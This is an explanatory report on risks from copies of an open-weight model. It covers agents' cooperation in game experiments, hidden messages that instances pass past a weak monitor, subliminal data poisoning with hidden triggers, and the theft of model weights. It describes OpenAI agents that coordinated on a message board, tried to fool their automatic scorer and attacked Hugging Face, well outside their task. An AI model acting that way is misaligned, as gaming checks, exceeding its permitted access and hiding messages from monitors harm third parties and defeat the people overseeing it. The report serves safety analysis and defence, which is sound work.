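The size of the effect depends on how similar the players are. If the other player makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 3b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if b is above one third. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice whenever it doesn't match, defecting earns b + 5(1 − b) points on average, so cooperating is better only if b is above 5/7, or about 71%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the reasoning of the models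 they tested, the first more often.

The researchers gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and had each play the game ten times at every level. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change happened below 80%. One of the six was Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released before K3. GPT-5.4 mini defected even when told the other player was completely similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at a score of 80%, then stopped cooperating as the score rose further.

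The cooperation seems to have been mostly selfish. In their written reasoning, the models generally argued that cooperating would earn them more points and rarely mentioned the other player's welfare. These results show that many models will rely on another agent if someone tells them it is similar and the payoffs are right, but they don't show that models feel loyalty to their copies.

The models were also easy to mislead about similarity. Some responded to similarity scores that were random noise, and when they judged another model's reasoning themselves, they tended to rate it as highly similar to their own. An agent that trusts others this readily may trust an impostor. That could help an attacker who wants the insurer's assistant to believe his messages, but it also makes any alliance between copies less dependable.

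Agents have more difficulty relying on each other in larger groups. In Kundu and colleagues' mathematical model, similar agents can fall short of their best joint result by at most 1 − b^(n−1) times the gap between the highest and lowest possible payoffs, where n is the number of agents and b is now the chance that another agent will switch its choice along with the first. If b is 0.95, the limit is 5% of that gap for two agents and 37% for ten. In their experiments, players also cooperated much less when there were more than two of them.

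Telling a model that it is playing itself can make it less cooperative. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a 20-round game. In each round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly. Each point a player put in returned only 0.8 to that player but raised the pair's total by 0.6. If both gave everything, each earned 16 points a round instead of 10.

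The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent and told others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. The effect of saying this depended on the rest of the instructions. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o gave about 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing itself. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, it gave about 3 points more. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round, the effect was never larger than 1.3 points for any model.

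A belief in a shared identity therefore isn't a reliable basis for joint action. The models played games for points and are older than K3, so the results are weak evidence of how often copies would cooperate on anything harmful. The results do show that small changes in the prompt can reverse the outcome, and the insurer controls the prompt of its own copy.

### Cooperation through text

Copies that can't share memory may still read each other's writing. The insurer's assistant reads emails from strangers, some of whom will have used Kimi K3 to write them. It also sends letters that a customer might paste into another copy.

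If the two copies seemed to act together, a person would usually be behind it. Someone who tests an email on an outside copy until it tricks the model, then sends it to the insurer, is using one copy to attack the other. This isn't meaningful cooperation between the copies, which would require one to put something into its text for the other to find, and the other to understand it and act on it.

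*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested the first part of this, whether one instance of a model can leave a message that another instance will understand. The first instance received two words, learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. A second instance of the same model, which could not see the first one's context, read the descriptions and had to name the target.

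Seven models played this game with 300 pairs of words. The researchers ran each pair twice, with a different word as the target each time, and counted a success only if the receiver was right both times. A receiver guessing at random would therefore score 25%, and a model could not score well by always choosing the first word.

In the easier condition, the sender could write anything, including the answer in plain words. In the harder condition, it had to hide the message from an ordinary reader. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played that reader, and any description it flagged counted as a failure.

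| Model | Success when free to say anything | Success under concealment, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 91.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.33% | 38.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.67% | 36.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.67% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.33% | 23.33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 4.67% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model from Google, scored far higher under concealment than the other six models, which scored between 4.67% and 64%. Scores below 25% are possible because unfinished and flagged descriptions count as failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, often used up its limit of 2,500 tokens while still reasoning about what to write. Its low score may reflect the limit more than its ability, and a later model with a higher limit could do better.

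Communication was less successful between different models. The researchers tested three models on 30 pairs on which each model had succeeded with its own instances, and the success rate between models ranged from 40% to 83%. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had selected pairs that worked within each model. Still, the results fit with the advantage that Aharon and colleagues found within one family.

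The instances in this experiment had the rules and instructions to cooperate, and they had no harmful goal. The receiver was also told that there was a message to find and that it had only two possible meanings. An assistant reading an ordinary email has none of that information. Shirnin and Kudelya warn against assuming that the same behaviour would arise in normal use.

The filter was also weak. GPT-4o-mini only had to catch what a casual reader would notice, so the scores don't show what would get past a careful monitor. The insurer has the same weights as any exact copy that might read its assistant's letters, so it could run another instance of K3 just to look for such messages. That instance might miss messages that a copy prepared to receive them would find, so it shouldn't be the only monitor.

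### What the agents did in the Hugging Face attack

AI instances cooperated on a large scale in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

All these instances were OpenAI's own agents, running on its computers during a test, so none was an outside copy. About 95% used an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, each meant to work alone. The exercises' designers estimated that 30–40% of them were impossible to solve in the intended way.

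The agents had begun leaving notes two months earlier. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run on 12 May couldn't get a file it needed, and left a message asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI later wiped this first message board, but on 8 July the agents found a new way to leave messages. About 1,200 of them eventually used the main board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

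The agents shared a practical goal. Many had an impossible task, and all wanted a passing score, so a general way to fool the automatic scorer would help everyone. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked. METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group (an agent could have several reasons).

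Many agents relied on each other almost immediately. They called one another "peers", and those with the same task called each other "exact duplicates". They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. METR thinks this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar problems. One agent that had used up much of its budget passed its notes to a newer one with the same task. The newer agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

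The agents also divided up the work, and some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but produce information for the others. One hesitated to give up a large remaining budget, then agreed after others pressed it. This is much stronger cooperation than in the point games, where models mostly cooperated when they expected to gain.

Similar dispositions also led to similar mistakes. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they held back because they believed a scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents worked for days to get around this check. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

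After one agent on the board accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One called the activity malicious and did not take part.

It is unclear how much of this came from recognising copies. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases. OpenAI writes that the internal model had also been in training while the earlier message board existed, so it may have learned there that looking for other agents is useful. The evidence is also limited because METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR found errors in that analysis and couldn't rule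 out that the model had presented a misleading picture.

Outside copies of Kimi K3 would find it harder to work with the insurer's assistant than OpenAI's agents found it to work with each other. Those agents had similar tasks at the same time, and a shared service where all of them could read and write. If the insurer's assistant can reach only approved addresses, a stranger's copy can email it but can't get it to join an outside message board. OpenAI's agents also left a great deal of evidence for a monitor to find, because they wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing and why. None of this helps if a copy says nothing and leaves the harm to others.

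### Does releasing weights make losing control more likely?

Researchers use "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody has a clear way to stop them. They disagree about whether open weights make this more likely. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework's risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

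Z.AI, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, releases open-weight models itself, so it has an interest in the answer. The omission is also limited, because the framework adopts limits on unacceptable outcomes from a companion document, and those limits cover loss of control. For now, the two organizations reject only the claim that publishing the weights adds to the danger.

The July attack gives them some support, because it involved only closed models running on their developer's own machines. Instances of a closed model can cooperate too, and a popular closed model runs in far more places than most open-weight models do.

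People who worry about open release point to copies that no one supervises. An organisation might monitor its own model perfectly and still install software that an outside copy had tampered with. This doesn't require the monitored model to cooperate, and human attackers do the same thing, but plentiful copies could make it more common. Shirnin and Kudelya raise another possibility, that an instance could leave instructions in published text, and that a later instance could read them and continue the work after someone had shut the first one down. (Text can also influence a model that trains on it, even if no copy intends anything.)

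Open weights might also help a model that is trying to spread. In Palisade's replication tests, the closed models installed public weights, the only ones available to them, though the researchers had instructed them to do so.

On the evidence so far, Tse and colleagues are probably right that nobody has demonstrated the added danger. But this is less reassuring than it seems, because developers can't watch the outside copies. If those copies did cooperate, the people best placed to notice might be victims who didn't know which model was involved.

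They argue that open-weight models should be held to a stricter standard because of misuse, and their argument also seems to apply to a model's own behaviour. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated its research model, encrypted it and blocked its researchers from using it. If the model had been open-weight, OpenAI could have done this only to its own copies.

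## Can unmonitored copies change the monitored model through its training data?

If the insurer never trains its copy of Kimi K3, text that outside copies write cannot change that copy's weights. The text can at most mislead the assistant while the assistant is reading it.

Outside copies could influence the monitored model through fine-tuning. If the insurer trains K3 on customers' letters and web articles, other copies of K3 may have written some of those texts, including copies that never refuse requests or that a stranger trained to have new habits. An article that openly recommends fraud is easy to find and delete, but it is harder to deal with text that changes the model while looking harmless to everyone who reads it. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

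### How a preference passes through numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect, and Nature published the study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the main experiment, the researchers gave one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the "teacher", a standing instruction to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy without the instruction, the "student", on the remaining lists and asked it to name its favourite animal.

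Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students trained this way named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named those favourites 12% of the time. The control is needed because fine-tuning on lists of numbers might change a model's answers about animals regardless of the teacher's preferences.

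The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. Students also picked up harmful behaviour from a teacher trained to behave badly, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and asked language models to find the hidden trait, but neither method worked reliably.

An insurer would train on sentences rather than lists of numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model, a version of GPT-4.1 with a favourite animal, paraphrase ordinary sentences about other subjects. They discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases named the teacher's favourite more often than a control did, by 19 percentage points for dolphins, 11 for eagles, and only 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves. The increase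 for owls could have been chance. When the teacher that favoured dolphins paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

### Why the starting weights matter

Fine-tuning a model for one habit can also change unrelated ones. Suppose a toy model's score for the word "owl" is a + b and its score for the number 87 is 2a, where a and b are weights. If someone trains a teacher from this model to favour owls, and the training raises a and b by 0.1 each, both scores rise by 0.2, although nobody intended to change the score for 87.

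A student with the original weights now trains on the teacher's numbers. For the student to write 87 as often as the teacher does, training must raise a by 0.1, which also raises the student's owl score by 0.1. The student therefore acquires half of the teacher's preference from data that doesn't mention animals.

A student model from another developer may have different connections. If its score for 87 is 2c, it can learn the same numbers by raising c without changing its owl score.

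Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the subject of the data. In symbols, the student's change never points away from the teacher's:

(student's change) · (teacher's change) ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding up the results. In the toy model this gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total can't be negative because the student is correcting differences that the teacher's change produced, and both changes act through the same connections.

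The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, and it covers only one tiny step, whereas real training takes hundreds or thousands of larger ones. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl teacher was only given an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such an instruction shifts the model's activations in a certain direction, and that training on the resulting text builds a similar shift into the student's weights. Where adding such a shift didn't produce a preference for an animal, as with raccoons and giraffes, the preference didn't pass to students either.

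Outside copies of K3 are therefore a special case, because every copy, exact or modified, began with the weights that the insurer now wants to train. Claude and ChatGPT have probably written far more of the web than K3 has, but their weights are different. The insurer's earlier fine-tuning may not protect its copy much. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think came from the same partly trained model, but training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano had no reliable effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

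A copy with unmodified weights can still be a teacher, since the owl teacher was an exact copy with one extra instruction. Text from a copy with no unusual instructions or training is closer to the control student's training data, and shouldn't pass on much that K3 doesn't already have.

### Does the effect depend on how the student trains?

Outsiders can no longer repeat the main experiment because OpenAI has withdrawn the fine-tuning service for those models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) instead reran the animal test on open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion weights. It confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5, but found it weaker in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B.

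The effect also varied with the trait. Preferences for politicians passed to students more strongly than preferences for animals did. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a Trump-favouring teacher named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was generally weaker when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

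All of these students were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of that set. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from LoRA. In their tests on Qwen2.5, it was strongest at middle ranks, weakened at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. If they were right, an organisation could avoid the problem by paying for full fine-tuning.

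Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the comparison and found that the result depended on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the amount of data. The earlier tests had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. With the best learning rate for each rank, students trained at the lowest ranks acquired the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student only 3%. With 500,000 different lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times was less effective than using new ones.

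*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports the effect with full fine-tuning, in a small research model, so the claim that it requires LoRA seems to be wrong. Nief and colleagues are still right that LoRA makes a large difference at the scale most organisations work at. This is bad news for the insurer, because K3 is so large that a company adapting it will almost certainly use LoRA.

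The learning-rate problem also makes the Ministral result less reassuring. van der Weijden and colleagues used only one rank and one learning rate, so other settings might have produced an effect. They suspect that some part of Mistral's training protects the model, but they haven't identified which part.

Researchers disagree about whether keeping a student model close to the original reduces subliminal learning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that penalising the student for departing from the original model's predictions, most heavily at the start, substantially reduced the effect. Feng and colleagues found that penalties meant to keep a model close to its original weights strengthened the effect. The studies used different penalties, so both results may be correct, but an organisation can't yet rely on a particular training setting for protection.

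### Transfer between different models

The theorem applies only to models with a shared start, but it doesn't rule out transfer between models without one. Tang and colleagues looked for such transfer in Pythia, a family of research models with several versions. Some versions began from the same random numbers, and others saw their original training text in the same order. They tried many training settings and counted a run as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

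| What teacher and student had in common (Pythia, number lists) | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| The same random start, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The same text order, different random start | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Two copies of K3 belong in the first row because they share the finished model. The other rows show that transfer also occurs between different models, but it is usually very small. In a few runs it was large, up to 61 points even in the last row. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability, so an organisation would probably have noticed the damage. Most of the detailed tests also used models with 160 million weights, tiny by current standards.

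The advantage of sharing a model with the teacher largely vanished when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A web page contains only the finished text, not these probabilities, so this result applies when a developer deliberately trains one model to imitate another.

Ordinary text can also pass a preference from one model family to another. In the blog post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma 3 wrote short answers to everyday questions while favouring, for example, the United Kingdom or Stalin. The researchers deleted every answer in which a filter or a language model detected the favourite. Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining answers still came to prefer it, or something close to it, such as Lenin instead of Stalin.

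The answers did contain faint hints. When asked for a metaphor for winter, for example, the UK-favouring model offered a tweed cloak. Some commenters on the post therefore wanted to keep the term "subliminal learning" for signals that only the same model can pick up. The distinction matters in practice because a signal that depends on K3's own weights may be meaningless to any person or other model. A hint that works on every model has some meaning, so a careful reader or a strong language model has a chance of finding it.

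### A firm that trains on web text

Suppose the insurer collects 100,000 web articles about insurance and fine-tunes K3 on them with LoRA. One advice site published 5,000 of these articles, and a modified copy of K3 wrote them all. The site's owner had trained that copy to send drivers to a particular chain of repair shops. The 5,000 articles are about life insurance and never mention cars. (The numbers are invented.)

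Several conditions for subliminal learning are present. The writer and the student come from the same weights, the insurer uses LoRA, and Gisler and colleagues have shown that ordinary sentences can carry a trait.

But the number experiments took all their training data from one teacher, and here 95% comes from elsewhere. Those other articles probably don't push K3 away from the repair chain, but they make the push towards it a much smaller part of the training. Web articles also lack the markers that separate the turns of a chat, and Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they left those markers out. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in models that had never had chat training, though, so the lack of markers isn't a dependable protection. Recommending one company to drivers is also a more complicated habit than naming an animal. The most likely result is a change too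 small to notice.

The risk is greater if the insurer downloads a ready-made training set in which one modified copy of K3 wrote all 100,000 questions and answers. This case closely resembles the experiments. Companies often use such sets because they are cheap, and an attacker could deliberately make one in which a filter would find nothing. The researcher Hollinsworth told Live Science, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, that he considers accidents more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. But deliberate misuse deserves more attention with an open-weight model, because anybody can prepare a teacher and publish its output.

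Modified copies could also have a combined effect. If many people give their copies different habits, the effects on K3 may largely cancel out. But copies without refusals all share that change, so text from many of them might weaken K3's refusals a little. None of the experiments described here used a copy with its refusals removed as the teacher. The closest evidence is a side effect that van der Weijden and colleagues noticed. Qwen normally refused to name a favourite politician in 20–25% of cases, and it refused less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured a politician. That teacher had instructions to pick a politician, so the result may be weak evidence about refusals in general.

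### Records of where the data came from

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* suggests that safety checks may need to cover the origins of models and training data, since reading the data may reveal nothing. For each text, the insurer could record the source, the date and, if a model wrote it, which model and under what instructions. If that model is available, the insurer can test it directly for unwanted behaviour. Gisler and colleagues think this may still work when inspecting the text doesn't.

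Dates alone would solve much of the insurer's problem. Moonshot AI released K3's weights in July 2026, so outside copies wrote none of the text reliably dated before then, which includes nearly all of the insurer's ten years of claims.

The records are weakest for new text from strangers. A customer who has K3 polish a letter won't mention it, and the owner of the advice site has a reason to put a human name on the articles. Records can identify which model to investigate, but they can't show that it was harmless. For newer text, the insurer can reduce the risk by limiting how much it takes from any one source.

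### A different base model

If the insurer suspects that copies of K3 wrote much of its data, it can fine-tune a Mistral or Qwen model on the data instead. This should remove most of the signal that depends on shared weights.

Changing the base model doesn't remove hints that have a meaning, which worked across model families in the blog post. The web also contains text by copies of Mistral and Qwen models, so changing the base helps only if the insurer knows which model wrote the suspicious part of the training data. Two products with different names may also share a base, as Writer's and Alibaba's models might.

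Alternatively, the insurer can keep K3 and paraphrase the training data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal. Another model should do the paraphrasing, because K3 could pick up a hidden habit from text paraphrased by a copy of itself, like the students in the dolphin experiment.

### Testing after training

The insurer can ask K3 the same questions before and after fine-tuning. It should also train a control version on only the texts from before July 2026, which takes fairly little compute with LoRA. If both versions change in the same way, the newer texts probably aren't responsible. Comparing the weights before and after, as described earlier, may show an unexpected change that doesn't appear in the answers.

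The test's result can depend heavily on the instructions the model is given. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standing instruction that described the student as ChatGPT. The student's answers mentioned wolves 98% of the time with that instruction, but only about 1% of the time with Qwen's usual one. The insurer should therefore test the assistant under the exact instructions its staff will use, and repeat the test whenever it changes them.

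Direct questions can miss a change as well. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice. Testing only for the teacher's trait can also miss larger changes in other traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of evaluations. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

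Behaviour that needs a trigger is the hardest to find. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on numbers generated by the teacher then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. If the insurer's test questions mentioned only men, they would not reveal this behaviour.

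Newer methods are designed to find the signal without prior knowledge of what it is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identified and prevented the transfer without making students worse at their task. Until outsiders have tested it, the insurer's best precaution is to keep the old weights and train only on texts whose origin it can explain. The assistant can still look up the other articles when needed, because doing so doesn't change its weights.

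## How does a leaked closed model differ from an openly released one?

Moonshot AI chose when to publish Kimi K3's weights. If a closed model's weights are stolen, its developer has no control over the timing and may not find out for months. Outsiders can then run the model without the developer's filters, as they do with K3. The harm depends first on whether the thief publishes the weights or keeps them.

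### Publishing stolen weights or keeping them secret

Suppose someone steals the weights of a closed model that is better at breaking into computers than any open-weight model. If the thief posts the files on a file-sharing network, anyone can download them, and the result is much like an open release. Criminals get the model, but the developer and security teams at least know it is out.

An intelligence service that obtained a closed model's weights would have good reasons to keep them to itself, because publishing them would give rival states the same tool and warn the people it wants to attack. If it keeps them secret, most users blocked by the developer's filters still have no other copy to use, so the filters prevent about as much ordinary misuse as before. But the service can run the model outside those filters, and it has staff, data centres and a list of targets who have no reason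 to prepare.

A criminal group might sell access to the model without sharing the files. Each new customer brings in money but makes it more likely that someone will reveal the operation. Secret weights can become public at any time, for example if a second thief steals and publishes them, and nobody can then make them secret again.

| | Open release | Leak, published | Leak, kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|
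| Who has the weights | Anyone who wants them | Anyone willing to download stolen files | The thief and a few partners, perhaps |
| Who knows | Everyone | Everyone, fairly soon | Possibly only the thief |
| Hardware | A laptop for small models, a rack of GPUs for the largest | Probably a rack of GPUs, for a leading model | The same, which a state can easily afford |
| Ability | Usually below the best closed models | Possibly well above any public model | Possibly well above any public model |
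| Safeguards in the weights | Present until someone removes them | Present until someone removes them | Present until the thief removes them |
| Safeguards outside the weights | Up to each user, as the developer knew in advance | Gone, though the developer may have relied on them | Gone, though the developer may have relied on them |
| Tests of the worst modified version | Rare, but possible before release | Only if the developer prepared for a leak | Only if the developer prepared for a leak |
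| A copy for defenders to study | Yes | Yes, with legal doubts | Only the developer's own |
| Code for running the model | Usually public | Missing, unless the thief took it too | Missing, unless the thief took it too |

### What the developer of a closed model may have relied on

The developer of a closed model can rely partly on filters and enforced rules of use, as Casper and colleagues describe. In July, filters on models including Claude Opus and Fable blocked Hugging Face's investigators, according to CBS News. Someone running stolen weights would not face such filters or have rules of use enforced against them by the developer.

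A developer that plans to release a model's weights has a reason to test what strangers could turn the model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A closed developer may mainly test whether its service is safe with the filters on, and passing that test is little evidence that the weights are safe without them.

Some risks are acceptable in a service but much less so in a stolen copy. Zhang reports that Anthropic, even after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic still offered the model to the public, through a service where it can watch for such use and close accounts. It could do neither with a stolen copy, and a state weapons programme is one of the likelier buyers of stolen weights.

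The code that runs K3 is public, but someone who steals a closed model's weights may have to reconstruct the code that runs it from the names and sizes of the tables of weights. Skilled engineers could probably do this, because most language models have broadly similar designs, but a casual downloader of the leaked weights would have to wait for someone else to do it.

Someone who steals a model's weights also doesn't learn how to train the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, so nobody can copy it as a single file. But some of it can leak in a short conversation or when a visitor sees a screen they shouldn't. A developer could therefore keep its weights perfectly secure and still leak know-how that helps a rival build a similar model.

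### LLaMA and Miqu

The best-known leak is of Meta's first LLaMA models. Meta announced the four models, which had 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the files kept circulating. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

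In a second, smaller case, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face in late January 2024, only in compressed form. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a closed Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had trained from Llama 2. He didn't demand that Hugging Face delete it and suggested, apparently in good humour, that the uploader credit Mistral.

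The Meta and Mistral leaks each came from an outsider to whom the company had given the weights, not from a break-in. Neither model was close to the best of its time. OpenAI announced GPT-4, which was far more capable, less than two weeks after the LLaMA leak. The leaked LLaMA models also had no trained refusals, since Meta had released them for researchers to build on. The leak therefore shows how fast weights spread, but not how fast people remove a leaked model's safeguards.

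Both thefts are publicly known because the thieves published what they stole. Any list of known leaks will consist mostly of such cases, because it can't include thefts by people who successfully keep quiet.

### The Fireworks break-ins of October 2026

No leading developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its main model's weights in 2025 or 2026. But attackers got some weights from Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers.

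On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 9 November it corrected this, saying that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Even with a specialist security firm helping it, Fireworks knew about the break-in for almost five weeks before it told the public that models were involved.

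In a second incident, attackers got into a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. On 24 October, they used this access to reach the machines and run their own program. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks said the compromised data included model weights.

It is unclear what the "incomplete" models were. Fireworks mostly serves open-weight models, so its customers' private weights would typically be fine-tuned versions of public ones, like the insurer's K3 trained on ten years of claims. Leaking such a file could seriously harm the insurer and its customers, but would hardly make dangerous abilities more widely available.

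According to Inc. Russia, one of the attackers also obtained an access key that Cursor, a maker of programming software, had given to Fireworks, and later used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks' investigators blamed the first break-in on a well-known, financially motivated group.

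Criminals who want money may not need the weights. Fireworks connects its break-ins to "LLMjacking", in which hackers take over a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Greig cites investigators at Google who saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in one day, and as much as $1 million at some organisations before someone cut off access. Buyers can use a closed model this way without its weights, but their requests still go through the provider's servers, where staff can notice them and revoke the credentials.

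The second break-in also suggests that the need for hardware may limit thieves less than it limits hobbyists. A group that can run its own programs on an AI company's machines might be able to run a stolen model there too, at least until someone notices the charges.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well developers guard their weights uses a scale from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied how an attacker might get a model's weights and how to prevent this. The report covers 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The researchers estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, then defined five levels of protection.

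| Level | Attackers the protection should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

The steps between levels are large. Level 3 assumes roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. Level 5 assumes a thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion, backed by a government's legal cover and existing spy network.

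In 2023, when RAND published an interim version, Nevo was more worried about later models than those available then. He told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models could plausibly matter a great deal to national security within two years. By December 2026, the US National Security Agency was warning that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the agency and other officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread.

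### How well developers protect their weights

The same week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. If so, both companies can probably stop ordinary criminals but not a determined effort by a state such as China.

The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither had fully reached level 3. The companies' replies don't seem to contradict her. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that Anthropic agreed it needs to invest more against advanced state attackers, while OpenAI cited its several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

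Anthropic had already admitted much of this in August. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic conceded in its risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the level required. This admission fits a rating just below level 3, because level 3 includes stopping insiders. The admission is fairly strong evidence, since a company rarely gains by exaggerating its own weaknesses.

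The protection therefore works better against the thieves most likely to sell or publish the weights than against those most likely to keep them secret. Disgruntled employees are the exception, since they may well want to publish them.

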